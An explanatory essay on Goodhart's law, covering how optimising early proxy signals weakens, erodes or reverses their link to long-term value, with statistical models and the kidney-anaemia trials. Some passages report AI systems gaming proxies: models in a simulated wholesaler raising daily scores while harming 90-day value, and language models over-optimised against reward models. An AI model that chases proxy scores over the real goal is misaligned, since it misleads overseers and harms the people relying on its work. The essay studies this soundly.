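# Why short-term signals stop predicting long-term value when they are optimised

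## Short-term signals and what it means to optimise them

People often pursue a distant outcome by using a measurement they can take early. For example, a dieter may want better health in ten years but can't observe that yet, so they weigh themselves after the first week and use the reading to decide whether to change the diet. Weight is a sensible guide as long as it predicts later health. It becomes a worse guide when the dieter starts trying to lower the reading itself. Drinking nothing on the morning of the weigh-in, or going on a crash diet that nobody could keep up for a month, lowers the reading but does little for the dieter's health over the next ten years.

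The reading on the scale is a short-term signal (S): a quantity that someone measures early and uses in place of the outcome that matters. Much of the literature calls it a proxy. The later outcome is the long-term value (V), and the horizon is the time between reading the signal and the arrival of the outcome. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a person, an organisation or an algorithm selects options, or changes its actions, to raise the signal. (For a dieter the good direction is down, so "raising" S means moving it whichever way counts as better.)

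Long-term outcomes take much longer to observe in some fields than in others. Doctors read biomarkers, such as lab measurements, when a trial would have to run for years to count survival, and search engine designers use clicks and time spent on a page in place of judgments of relevance. Both examples appear in *YC Bench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting which start-ups will do best, which uses an early score because the outcomes of interest take seven to ten years to settle. Online platforms face the same problem on a large scale. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Its standard case is a change to a ranking algorithm, where the team has seven days of clicks, likes and return visits and wants to know how many people will use the service daily in six months. The participants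 agreed that experiments long enough to observe such outcomes directly were not feasible. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (Lal, Imbens and Hull, 2026) points out the same difficulty with customer retention and lifetime spending, for which firms use what they can measure before the experiment ends.

### Choosing by the signal and acting on the signal

Suppose a clinic has a limited number of places on a year-long programme and gives them to the applicants who lost most weight in a trial week. The clinic has selected among the existing options without changing anyone's weight. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) models selection pressure as a threshold: the decision-maker admits only those states of the world in which the measure reaches some value, and raises the pressure by raising that value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application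 to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) expresses it as the fraction of options kept, so keeping the best 1 per cent by the measure is stronger pressure than keeping the best half.

An applicant who skips water before the weigh-in is intervening, which means acting to change S. Whether V also changes depends on how the action works. An action's treatment effect on a quantity is the difference it makes to that quantity, compared with not taking the action. An action can affect S and V differently, so knowing its treatment effect on S is not enough to determine its treatment effect on V.

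A positive correlation between S and V in ordinary data describes cases that arose before anyone tried to maximise S. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that such a correlation does not establish that the policy with the highest expected proxy value also has the highest expected target value. It adds that some proxies stay reliable when optimised, depending on the measure, the available choices and the environment, so anyone who plans to use a signal needs to test it under the kind of optimisation it will face.

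In practice the two forms of pressure are often mixed. Each experiment on a platform is an intervention on users, and the company then selects, from many such interventions, those that moved the early metrics most. This works only if the short-run effects of the interventions are related to their long-run effects. A correlation between early and later activity across users is a poor substitute. Sigerson and colleagues explain that people who are very active in their first week tend to be active months later partly because they have free time, which a change to a ranking algorithm does not increase.

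### What it can mean for the correlation to weaken

Writers on this subject say that optimisation "weakens" or "breaks" the link between a signal S and long-term value V, but they mean at least three different things, which call for quite different responses. In lost correlation, S and V correlate less among the chosen options. In shortfall, V rises, but by less than its earlier relation to S would predict. In reversal, V falls as S continues to rise.

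Lost correlation is the least alarming, and it can happen while the choice still pays. Take a large population in which S and V both follow bell curves and correlate at 0.7, and measure each in standard deviations from its own average. Selection by S then has these effects:

| Options kept | Average S | Average V | Correlation of S and V among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
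| Top 10 per cent by S | 1.75 | 1.23 | 0.37 |
| Top 1 per cent by S | 2.67 | 1.87 | 0.29 |

The correlation falls by more than half while V keeps rising. Everybody in the top 1 per cent has a high S, so differences in S are small and can explain little of the remaining difference in V. If a clinic checked its admission rule using only the patients it had admitted, it would find that trial-week weight loss predicted little about them, and it might drop a rule that was working well.

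Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this pattern benign. They consider the case where the goal and the error in the measure are jointly normal, and the goal varies more than the error. They prove that as the selection threshold rises, the correlation between the measure and the goal among the options above it tends to zero, while the expected value of the goal grows without limit. In earlier work on the case where the goal and the error are independent, El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that the correlation approaches zero extremely slowly.

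Whether there is a shortfall depends on what the chooser expected. A clinic that expected its top 1 per cent to be as far above average in later health as in early weight loss would have predicted 2.67 and got 1.87. A more careful clinic that had already worked out the average V at each level of S would have predicted 1.87 and seen no shortfall. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height is correlated with ability, but a coach who takes the general trend at face value will be predictably disappointed in the players picked. Allowing for noise in the estimate removes the disappointment but does not necessarily lead to better picks. A shortfall is more serious when the fitted relation itself stops holding, because selection has reached values of S that nobody had observed before or because someone has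 found a new way of moving S.

Majka and El-Mhamdi use "weak" for a pattern close to shortfall but not identical to it. They call Goodhart's law weak when the expected value of the goal stays below its maximum no matter how hard one optimises the measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had earlier used the word differently, calling over-optimisation weak when it is merely useless to the goal and strong when it harms the goal.

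The harmful case is reversal, in which optimising the measure makes the goal worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which the measure's errors are largest for the options with the least true value, so pushing the measure to its limit drives the goal to its minimum. In medicine, the equivalent for treatments is called the surrogate paradox. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) give a practical example in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, where AI models ran the buying desk of a simulated produce wholesaler for 90 days. Training a model on scores for restocking single items raised its daily scores but lowered the value of the business at 90 days, a failure that could not have been detected from the daily scores alone.

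### Goodhart's remark and the four mechanisms

The general idea is named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In 1975, as an adviser at the Bank of England, he remarked in a half-joking footnote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He was thinking of the relation between the amount of money people held and a few other variables, chiefly income, prices and interest rates. Around 1970 the Bank's economists had found this relation to be fairly stable, and the Bank used that stability as one argument for lifting its direct controls on bank lending in 1971.

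The relation for broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, broke down almost at once. Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a Bank research paper of 1974, fitted equations to the years from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and compared their forecasts with the next ten quarters. The broad-money equation forecast too little growth in nine of the ten, and in eight of those the error was more than twice the equation's standard error. The equation for narrow money forecast much better, with only two errors of that size. Hacche's main explanation was the reform. Banks freed from the old restraints had begun to bid against one another for large deposits, and interest-bearing money had become more attractive to hold. The relation could break down without anyone manipulating the money figures, because the policy that relied on it had changed the behaviour that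 produced it.

Most people now know the remark in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her wording is easier to remember than the original but much less precise, since it can mean lost correlation, shortfall or reversal.

Manheim and Garrabrant sort these failures by cause. They name four mechanisms, which often occur together, and warn that these do not match what Goodhart himself discussed.

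Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise in the signal. Selecting for high values of an imperfect signal also selects for errors that raise it, so the applicants who lose the most weight in the trial week will include a disproportionate number of people who happened to be retaining water on the first day.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the signal to values where its relation to the outcome no longer holds. For example, losing weight may go with better health among people who have weight to lose, but not when it continues to starvation. Demski and Garrabrant find this type especially worrying because weak optimisation may never reach the values where the signal fails, and so gives little or no warning.

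In causal Goodhart, someone changes the signal in a way that does not affect the outcome. The applicant does this by skipping water, and someone who carried an umbrella to make it rain would be doing the same.

The remaining type, adversarial Goodhart, involves a second party with its own goals. Applicants who want a place on the programme may eat heavily before the first weigh-in so that their weight loss over the week looks larger. This type appears in schooling, lending and other fields when people respond to being measured, and they may do so by exploiting noise, extremes or causal shortcuts.

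Demski and Garrabrant suggest, as a rough guide, that the types tend to appear in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial as optimisation power increases. This seems to suit a search algorithm of steadily growing strength better than it suits people, since an applicant needs very little optimisation power to skip a glass of water or eat a large breakfast.

### What a long horizon adds

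None of these mechanisms strictly requires a delay, but delay makes them harder to catch, first because errors come to light late. In Bansal and colleagues' wholesale simulation, for example, restaurants and caterers do not complain when the buyer delivers less than they ordered. They trim later orders instead, and three weeks of 10 per cent shortfalls eventually reduce a customer's volume by two-thirds. Nine leading AI models ran 323 simulated quarters in which customers behaved this way. In 69 of them, the model at some point wrote that its own short deliveries explained the falling orders. In 12 of those, it also extended protection to all six customer accounts within three days. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 attributed the fall to outside demand on day 33 and started covering shortfalls on day 71, with less than three weeks of the quarter left.

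That wrong diagnosis was understandable, because over a long horizon other influences intervene between S and V. For example, if a quantity correlates at 0.9 with itself a month later, and each month depends on the past only through the month before, then the correlation over a year is 0.9^12, or about 0.28. Many real quantities persist better than that, but a signal that is excellent at one month may still be mediocre at twelve without anyone having optimised it. Anyone who then selects hard on it starts from the weaker correlation. Past decisions can also distort the data people learn from. In the wholesale simulation, as in a real shop, the sales log omits customers who would have bought an item that was out of stock, so it understates demand.

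A long horizon also allows many rounds of optimisation before any outcome is known. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms with more than ten million monthly users run between 10,000 and 100,000 experiments a year, sometimes more, and cite a survey of 13 organisations in which most experiments lasted two weeks or less. At the lower rate, a company that cares about results at six months will have started about 5,000 more experiments before it sees the first one's result. If the early metric has a consistent bias, it can skew all of those decisions in the same direction. The workshop's participants did not think this usually ended badly, because in their experience the short-run and long-run effects of a change nearly always had the same sign, although the size of the effect often changed.

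When a learning algorithm does the optimising, the rounds are even faster, and the long-term outcome may never enter the process. *Position* (2026), a paper on language models and human well-being, treats this as a problem of credit assignment, the task of working out which earlier actions contributed to a later result. Feedback about the outcome becomes sparse and noisy as the time horizon grows, while signals such as engagement or apparent helpfulness are available at every turn of a conversation. Training then drifts towards these frequent signals, even if its designers would agree that the long-term outcome matters more.

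## Choosing options by a noisy early reading

The clinic that admits applicants by their weight loss in a trial week is relying on one noisy reading. Let S be an applicant's early weight loss and V their health a year later, each measured in standard deviations from the average applicant. If S and V are jointly normal, so that a scatter plot of them forms an elliptical cloud, and their correlation is r, then V splits into two parts:

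V = r × S + √(1 − r²) × e

Here e stands for everything about later health that cannot be predicted from the trial week. It averages zero, has a standard deviation of one and is independent of S, so choosing applicants by S does not change its average. The expected V of an applicant with S = s is therefore r × s. With a correlation of 0.6, an applicant two standard deviations above average in the trial week will, on average, be 1.2 standard deviations above average a year later.

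The missing 0.8 is regressional Goodhart, which Manheim and Garrabrant call unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Why the tails come apart*, an essay on the same effect, gives an example from baseball. A pitch's speed as it leaves the hand predicts its speed across the plate very well, but the fastest pitches at the hand are not the fastest at the plate.

Selecting on S still raises the average V. The top tenth of applicants by S average 1.75 on S, so at r = 0.6 they average 1.05 on V. The top hundredth average 1.60 on V, and the top thousandth average 2.02. Each tenfold increase in selectivity adds less than the one before.

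### The correlation left after selection

Psychologists use the term range restriction for the narrowing of S that weakens its correlation with V among the people chosen. The standard formula, which R Documentation's *rangeCorrection* attributes to Thorndike's work of 1949, gives the correlation inside the chosen group as

r′ = r × k / √(1 − r² + r² × k²)

where k is the standard deviation of S among the chosen divided by its standard deviation among all applicants. For the top tenth of a normal distribution k is 0.41, and a correlation of 0.6 falls to 0.29. Putting 1/k in place of k runs the formula backwards and recovers 0.6 from 0.29.

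Medical schools that select students by their grades can make grades look like weaker predictors than they are. In 1973 Sir George Smart told a conference of the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, that examinations were poor predictors of future performance. His evidence was the low correlation between later results and A-level grades, the marks from British school-leaving examinations. *Construct-level predictive validity of educational attainment and intellectual aptitude tests*, an analysis of six long-running British studies, calls this inference a key error because such correlations include only students who were admitted. It adds that the ceiling on grades hides differences among the best applicants, which lowers the correlation further. Better data are hard to get because, as *The Academic Backbone* points out, applicants rejected for poor grades never sit medical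 school examinations.

According to Gross and Fleischman, in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, the formula requires a straight-line relation between S and V, equal scatter around that line at every level of S, and selection on S alone. Le and Schmidt (2006) say that the last condition rarely holds. Suppose the clinic also considers motivation. Patients it admits despite modest weight loss will tend to be unusually motivated and may do well for that reason, which lowers the correlation between S and V among those admitted. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, describe such compensation as a separate reason why schools underestimate their tests. *Predictive validity of admission tests and educational attainment on preclinical academic performance* deals with it by correcting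 for all the selection variables together, using their variances and covariances among all applicants.

### How the gain fades with the horizon

The same rule gives the loss from delay. Suppose again that the correlation between an option's quality in one month and the next is 0.9, and that it compounds over time. If someone measures current quality perfectly and keeps the top 1 per cent of options, those options average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. A month later they average 0.9 × 2.67, or 2.4. After 23 months the correlation is 0.9^23, about 0.09, and they average only 0.24 standard deviations above the mean. The advantage halves roughly every six and a half months.

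A more precise early reading does little to fix this. If the reading correlates at 0.6 with current quality, the gain after 23 months is 0.14, and a perfect reading would raise it only to 0.24. Taking the same imperfect reading a year later means going without the benefits of selection for that year, but it raises the gain at month 23 to 0.50, more than a perfect early reading would achieve.

These figures depend on how quality changes. If 30 per cent of the variance in quality is permanent and the rest fades, the correlation from one month to the next can still be 0.9, but the correlation after 23 months is about 0.32. The gain is then 0.85, more than three times the earlier figure. One month's data is not enough to distinguish the two cases. Even a correlation estimated over the full horizon can mislead if the early and late readings come from the same experiment and share its errors.

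### Correcting the estimate without changing the choice

The highest of several noisy readings is usually too high, even if each reading is unbiased. This is the optimizer's curse, a term from a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. *Optimizer's curse* reproduces their example of three options, each worth zero, with independent readings whose errors have a standard deviation of one. The highest reading averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option will, on average, get 0.85 less than its reading. Learning algorithms that take the highest of several estimated values overestimate for the same reason.

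The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each reading towards the average by an amount that depends on how noisy it is. Neyman (2023), in *How much do you believe your results?*, imagines a government agency that runs trials of 2,000 health interventions. True quality varies with a standard deviation of one, and so does the error in each trial. The agency should multiply each result by

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

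which here is one half. A trial result of 4 implies an expected quality of 2, because luck contributed as much as merit.

This factor is r² rather than r because the result is in its original units. Quality and result correlate at 0.71, and a result of 4 is 2.83 standard deviations above average, so the earlier rule also gives 2. The two scales are easy to confuse. According to a comment on Neyman's essay, *Why the tails come apart* does this when it says that, with a correlation of 0.71, something four standard deviations above average on one measure should be 2 above average on the other. The comment puts the correct figure at about 2.8.

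To shrink the readings, we need to know how much true quality varies, which we can partly estimate from the readings themselves. If the readings have a variance of 2 and sampling error accounts for 1, true quality must account for the other 1. Smith and Winkler used a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the spread of quality from the whole set of options and adjusts each option's estimate accordingly. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, mentions a paper published a year after theirs that took much the same approach.

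When all the readings are equally noisy, shrinkage moves them all toward the average by the same proportion, so their order doesn't change. The agency would promote the same ten interventions, and the clinic would admit the same applicants. Shrinkage is still useful for deciding whether to act at all. If an intervention is worth its cost only at a quality of 3 or more, a result of 4 seems high enough, but after shrinkage the agency's estimate is 2, which is below the threshold.

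When some trials are noisier than others, shrinkage does change the ranking. In Neyman's next example, half the trials have errors with a standard deviation of three, and the agency should count only a tenth of the effect they measure. Nearly all the highest raw results come from these noisy trials. After shrinkage, the top ten almost certainly come from the accurate ones. Even if the interventions in the noisy trials are better on average by one standard deviation, the top option after shrinkage will probably still come from an accurate trial.

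Unequal persistence has the same effect over a long horizon. Suppose one option has a current quality of 2.5 and a month-to-month correlation of 0.8, while another has a quality of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.95. After a year, their expected qualities are 0.17 and 0.81. The option that looked much worse at the start is the better choice, and even a perfect early reading would not have shown this.

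The problem is worse when nobody knows how noisy each trial was, because a very high result is then evidence that the trial was noisy. Neyman models this with a wide range of possible noise levels, most of them between one and three. Expected quality rises with the result up to about 2.8, where it reaches 0.57, and then falls. Picking the highest result can therefore mean choosing an option with lower expected quality than one with a more modest result.

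### When a few errors are enormous

Mixing accurate and very inaccurate readings produces occasional errors far larger than expected from a bell curve. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the error grows, and light-tailed otherwise. Whether stricter selection keeps increasing long-term value depends largely on which type of distribution the errors have.

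Suppose, for example, that half the options are good (V = 1), half are poor (V = 0), and S is V plus an error unrelated to V. To reach a bar of 10, a good option needs an error of at least 9 and a poor one needs an error of at least 10. Selection helps to the extent that errors of at least 10 are rarer than errors of at least 9. The table gives the share of good options among those that reach the bar, for three error distributions. The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1, the exponential errors exceed x with probability e^−x, and the power-law errors exceed x with probability 1/x³ (for x of at least 1).

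| Bar for S | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 3 | 94% | 73% | 77% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |

With normal errors, each extra unit of error reduces the probability by a larger factor than the last, so raising the cutoff increasingly favours good options. With exponential errors, each extra unit is always 2.7 times rarer, so good options have the same advantage however high the cutoff is. With power-law errors, a very large error is almost as likely as a slightly smaller one, so poor options clear a high cutoff almost as easily as good ones.

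El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove results of this kind for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an error independent of it. As the selection threshold rises, the average goal among the chosen options rises and then levels off if the errors are exponential. If the errors follow a power law, it rises, drops sharply, and eventually returns to its level in the unselected population. During the drop, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the chosen options. This happens because a power-law error that exceeds some value x does so by an average amount proportional to x. Worse options need larger errors to pass the threshold, so on average they exceed it by more and score highest.

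They draw a rule of thumb from this case for how selective one can safely be. If the measure and the goal correlate at 0.99, one should keep at least the top 14 per cent, and keeping only the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule assumes a bounded goal, power-law errors and a very accurate measure, so the rule is a poor guide for a clinic with normally distributed errors and a correlation of 0.6. It does show that a high correlation across all options gives little protection if the errors have heavy tails.

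The result changes if the goal also has heavy tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that when both goal and error follow power laws and the goal's tail is heavier, the correlation among the chosen options approaches one as selection gets stricter. If the error's tail is heavier, the correlation eventually turns negative, though this may require very strict selection. In their computed example, where the error's standard deviation is 1/256 of the goal's, the correlation turned negative only when they kept about one option in four million.

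Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove more general versions, again for errors independent of V. If the error's tail thins faster than any exponential and V has a finite average but no upper limit, the expected V of the options above the bar grows without limit as the bar rises. If the error is heavy-tailed (they use a slightly stricter condition called subexponential) and V's tail is sufficiently lighter, the expected V falls back to its unselected average as the bar rises, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, the essay that grew into their paper, explains the contrast by how a very high S usually arises. With normal distributions, V and the error are usually both moderately high. With heavy tails, one is usually enormous and the other ordinary, and the enormous one is nearly always the error if its tail is heavier.

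Averages over many people have roughly normal sampling errors, so the light-tailed results are a reasonable guide to sampling error in a large trial or platform experiment. Other errors, such as those from a faulty instrument or a badly designed study, do not average out. Bailey (2016) analysed 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and other sciences, and compared the differences between measurements of the same quantity with their stated uncertainties. Disagreements of five standard deviations were up to 100,000 times more frequent than they would be under a normal distribution. The differences often came close to a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no average. Some of this must be because scientists understate their uncertainty, but a person choosing by the published figures faces the same problem whatever the cause.

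True effects can be heavy-tailed too. One reader of *How much do you believe your results?* objects that if the best intervention is ten standard deviations better than the average one, normal errors will hardly affect its estimate. Another reports that a Cauchy distribution fits more than 20,000 standardised effects from the Cochrane database of medical trials, so one should shrink small effects heavily and very large ones very little. Under Neyman's model of unknown noise, one should do nearly the opposite. An extremely good early result is credible only if options that good are more common than errors that large, which cannot be determined from the result alone.

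### Whether unrelated noise can do harm

When errors are independent, selection never leaves the chosen options worse, on average, than a random draw. Whatever the shape of the error, an option with a higher V needs less luck to clear a given bar, so it is at least as likely to clear it as an option with a lower V. The average V of the options that clear the bar therefore cannot fall below the population average. Some readers of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected to the word "catastrophic" for this reason, since returning to the starting point wastes effort but is not a disaster. The authors agreed that under independence V cannot end up lower than it began.

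*Constructing Goodhart*, an essay about finding the simplest model in which optimising a proxy does harm, quotes John Maxwell's argument that if a proxy is the goal plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size, one should maximise it as hard as possible, because its highest value will tend to come where both the goal and the noise are high. This is right for normal errors, but with the power-law errors in the table, a chooser who stopped at a bar of 2 would do much better than one who went on to 10. Unrelated noise can make extreme selection worse than moderate selection, but not worse than choosing at random.

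Lasting harm requires the error to depend on V, but dependence alone is not enough. In the benign case that Majka and El-Mhamdi describe, the error can be correlated with V. Expected V then grows in proportion to the covariance of S and V, which is positive whenever V varies more than the error.

Other kinds of dependence are harder to notice. Kwa and colleagues consider a V that follows a standard normal distribution and a signal that measures V perfectly, except for options within one standard deviation of the average, where it adds normal errors with a variance of 4. The errors are light-tailed and unbiased at every level of V. Yet the options whose signal exceeds a very high threshold are almost all mediocre ones with large errors, because options with a V that high are even rarer. The average V of the selected options never rises much above 1, however high the threshold. (The paper puts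 the limit at 0, but it works out at 1.) If every option had the same error distribution as the mediocre ones, the average V would rise without limit as the threshold rose. Measuring the best options more accurately, but not the mediocre ones, therefore makes selection much less effective.

In an example by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the expected goal falls towards minus infinity as selection on the measure gets stricter. The measure's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, so checking the average or variance would reveal no problem, but the error's tail is heavier where the goal is worse. Lighter tails do not always reduce the harm. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of reversal, where large errors also go with low values of the goal, the goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter.

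Some evidence from AI suggests that dependence between errors and quality matters in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which are programs trained to predict how highly people would rate a piece of text, and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. If the errors were independent of quality, optimising such scores should keep raising true quality. But earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues had found that optimising small reward models too hard lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality.

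A critic of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* argues that independence was never a plausible assumption for the most worrying cases. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world full of artificial smiling faces, and that failure doesn't resemble random noise. *Constructing Goodhart* looks for the cause in trade-offs. In its example, a factory judged on the number of nails it makes can at first raise output by removing waste, without reducing quality. Once the easy improvements are gone, it can make more nails only by making them smaller, and past some point each increase in the count lowers the value of what the factory produces.

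## Pushing the signal beyond the range in which it predicted

A signal can fail even when it contains no noise. Suppose that S determines V exactly, by the rule V = 3S − S², and that the people in the available data have S values spread evenly between 0 and 1. S and V then correlate at 0.99, and the best straight line through the data, V = 2S + 1/6, is never wrong by more than 1/6 in that range.

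Someone who trusts that line will push S as high as possible. V rises to 2.25 at S = 1.5, then falls, returning to zero at S = 3. At S = 4 the line predicts 8.2, but V is −4. This is a simple case of extremal Goodhart. Shrinking the estimates would not help, because there are no random errors for selection to favour.

A careful analyst might notice that the relationship is curved, since V rises three times as fast at S = 0 as at S = 1. Fitting a quadratic would locate the peak exactly, but only because the true curve happens to be quadratic. The table compares the true curve with two others that are identical to it up to S = 1. Beyond that point, one levels off, following 3 − e^(1−S), and the other continues in a straight line, S + 1.

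| S | V if the curve turns | V if it levels off | V if it keeps rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.39 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.63 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.86 | 4 |
| 4 | −4 | 2.95 | 5 |

All three curves have the same height and slope at S = 1, and the joins could be made as smooth as desired. A million more observations between 0 and 1 would fit all three equally well, so the choice between them must be based on something other than the old data. If V is also noisy, even the bend is hard to detect. When the noise has a standard deviation of 1, it takes about 720 observations to put the estimated curvature two standard errors from zero.

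### Why more haemoglobin looked better

Doctors treating kidney disease saw this kind of reversal with haemoglobin, the protein in red blood cells that carries oxygen. Failing kidneys make too little erythropoietin, the hormone that stimulates bone marrow to produce red cells, so patients become anaemic. Since the 1980s doctors have been able to inject manufactured versions such as epoetin, which raise haemoglobin within weeks, while counting heart attacks, strokes and deaths takes years.

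There were good reasons to expect that raising haemoglobin would help patients with kidney disease. Schmidt and Dalton, who both had ties to makers of the drugs used to raise it, reviewed the evidence in *Treating anemia of chronic kidney disease in the primary care setting* (2007). When blood carries too little oxygen, the heart has to pump more of it, and eventually its main chamber thickens. In a Canadian study of kidney patients, each drop in haemoglobin of 0.5 grams per decilitre (g/dL) was associated with 32 per cent higher odds of such thickening. Among 59,772 adults with heart failure, those with haemoglobin below 9 g/dL died at about three and a half times the rate of those between 13 and 14 g/dL. Risk rose again only above 17 g/dL, well beyond the levels doctors were aiming for.

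Treatment also seemed to help, since raising haemoglobin from below 10 g/dL to above it made patients feel better. *Hypoxia-Inducible Factor and Its Role in the Management of Anemia* describes the natural inference that full correction should help more than partial correction. Hardly anyone had tested this. *Erythropoiesis-stimulating agent dosing, haemoglobin and ferritin levels in UK haemodialysis patients 2005–13* (Birnie, Caskey and colleagues, 2016) reports that doctors at first thought randomised trials unnecessary and even unethical, because a control group would have stayed anaemic.

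### The trials

In *The Effects of Normal as Compared with Low Hematocrit Values*, Besarab, Bolton and colleagues (1998) reported the first large test, in dialysis patients who also had heart disease. They aimed for a haematocrit (the percentage of blood volume made up of red cells) of 42 per cent, which is normal, in one group and 30 per cent in the other. They stopped the trial early, after 183 deaths in the normal-haematocrit group and 150 in the low one.

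Yet within each group, the patients with the highest haematocrit were the least likely to die. Relias Media's *Normal vs. Low Hematocrit Values in Patients with Cardiac Disease Receiving Hemodialysis* reports that the risk of death was about 30 per cent lower for each 10-point rise in haematocrit. Later trials did not explain this discrepancy. *The normal hematocrit cardiac trial revisited* (2009) notes that none of them had linked higher attained haemoglobin to more deaths within a treatment group.

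The two findings are compatible if healthier patients respond better to the drug. Suppose half the patients are robust and half are frail, and that under the low target 10 per cent of the robust and 40 per cent of the frail die. Suppose also that robust patients reach a higher haematocrit than frail ones under either target. If the high target adds five percentage points to everyone's risk of death, overall mortality rises from 25 to 30 per cent, yet under either target the patients with the higher haematocrit still die much less often. Only the comparison between the randomised groups measures the effect of the higher target.

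Readers of the 1998 article could easily have attributed the harm to chance. In *The health-related quality of life was not improved by targeting higher hemoglobin*, Coyne (2012) compared the article with the fuller report filed with the US Food and Drug Administration. The higher target had raised the risk of death or heart attack by 28 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 6 to 56 per cent). The article gave only a much wider interval, from a 10 per cent decrease to a 90 per cent increase, and didn't explain that it was a 99.9 per cent interval. Coyne thinks fuller disclosure would have raised doubts about the drug's safety earlier.

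*Correction of Anemia with Epoetin Alfa in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Singh, Szczech and colleagues, 2006) reports CHOIR, a trial that tested the same question in patients not yet on dialysis. The trial randomly assigned 1,432 people to a haemoglobin target of 13.5 or 11.3 g/dL, and was designed to detect a 25 per cent reduction in a combined outcome of death, heart attack, stroke and hospital admission for heart failure. Instead, 125 patients in the high-target group had one of these events, against 97 in the low-target group. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of events over time, was 1.34, with a confidence interval of 1.03 to 1.74. Quality of life improved about equally in both groups. The trial's monitoring board recommended stopping early because the chance of showing a benefit had fallen below 5 per cent.

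Critics pointed out that the groups differed at the start. More patients in the high-target group had a history of high blood pressure or heart bypass surgery, and a report by the trial's sponsor added that their heart failure was more severe. After adjustment for such differences, the hazard ratio was 1.24, with an interval of 0.95 to 1.62, according to *Renal association clinical practice guideline on Anaemia of Chronic Kidney Disease* (Mikhail, Brown and colleagues, 2017). This weakens CHOIR as proof of harm but still doesn't support the original hope of a benefit, since even the favourable end of the interval is only a 5 per cent reduction.

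The largest trial, TREAT, compared a related drug with a placebo in 4,038 patients who had diabetes, kidney disease and anaemia. The treated group had a haemoglobin target of about 13 g/dL, and patients on placebo received the drug only if their haemoglobin fell below 9 (Teehan and Benz, 2011, *An Update on the Controversies in Anemia Management in Chronic Kidney Disease*). Deaths and cardiovascular events were about equally common, at 31.4 per cent with the drug and 29.7 per cent without. Strokes were more common with the drug, occurring in 101 treated patients and 53 on placebo, a hazard ratio of 1.92. But the drug reduced the proportion of patients who needed blood transfusions from 24.5 to 14.8 per cent.

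Guideline writers lowered their targets. The US National Kidney Foundation raised the top of its recommended haemoglobin range from 12 to 13 g/dL in 2006, then returned to a range of 11 to 12 in 2007. The FDA advised 10 to 12 the same year. British guidelines first set an upper limit in 2007, at 12.5, and lowered it to 12 in 2010. Birnie and colleagues found that the share of British dialysis patients above 12 g/dL also fell, from 36 per cent at the start of 2005 to 22 per cent at the end of 2013.

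### The level reached or the dose needed

The trials used a drug to hold sick people at a haemoglobin of 13.5 g/dL. That level is ordinary in healthy adults, but the earlier data did not cover sick people held there by a drug. *Time-updated patterns of hemoglobin and hematocrit and the risk of CKD progression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a cohort of 730 Chinese kidney patients, the disease progressed least in those with the highest haemoglobin, between 14.5 and 16 g/dL. But only nine of the 241 patients who started above 13 g/dL were taking iron or an erythropoietin-type drug. A larger cohort of this kind would describe more precisely the people whose own bodies keep their haemoglobin high, but would still reveal very little about the drug.

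The harm could have come from the high haemoglobin level itself, which would make the failure extremal, and reaching that level by any other means would be just as dangerous. It could also have come from the doses needed to reach that level. The failure would then be causal, because the drug does damage that is not reflected in haemoglobin levels, and a gentler way of reaching 13.5 g/dL might be safe. CHOIR cannot distinguish between these explanations, because patients in the high-target group received nearly twice as much epoetin (11,215 units a week against 6,276).

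Later analyses of CHOIR suggest that high doses of epoetin alfa caused the harm. *Secondary analysis of the choir trial epoetin-α dose and achieved hemoglobin outcomes* (Szczech, Barnhart and colleagues, 2008) found no added risk from the higher target among patients who reached their target, but high doses were associated with more events. *Cardiovascular toxicity of epoetin-alfa in patients with chronic kidney disease* (McCullough, Barnhart and colleagues, 2013) found that patients on more than about 10,000 units a week had 2.5 to 3.6 times the risk of a comparison group on low doses with mid-range haemoglobin, whatever haemoglobin level the high-dose patients had reached.

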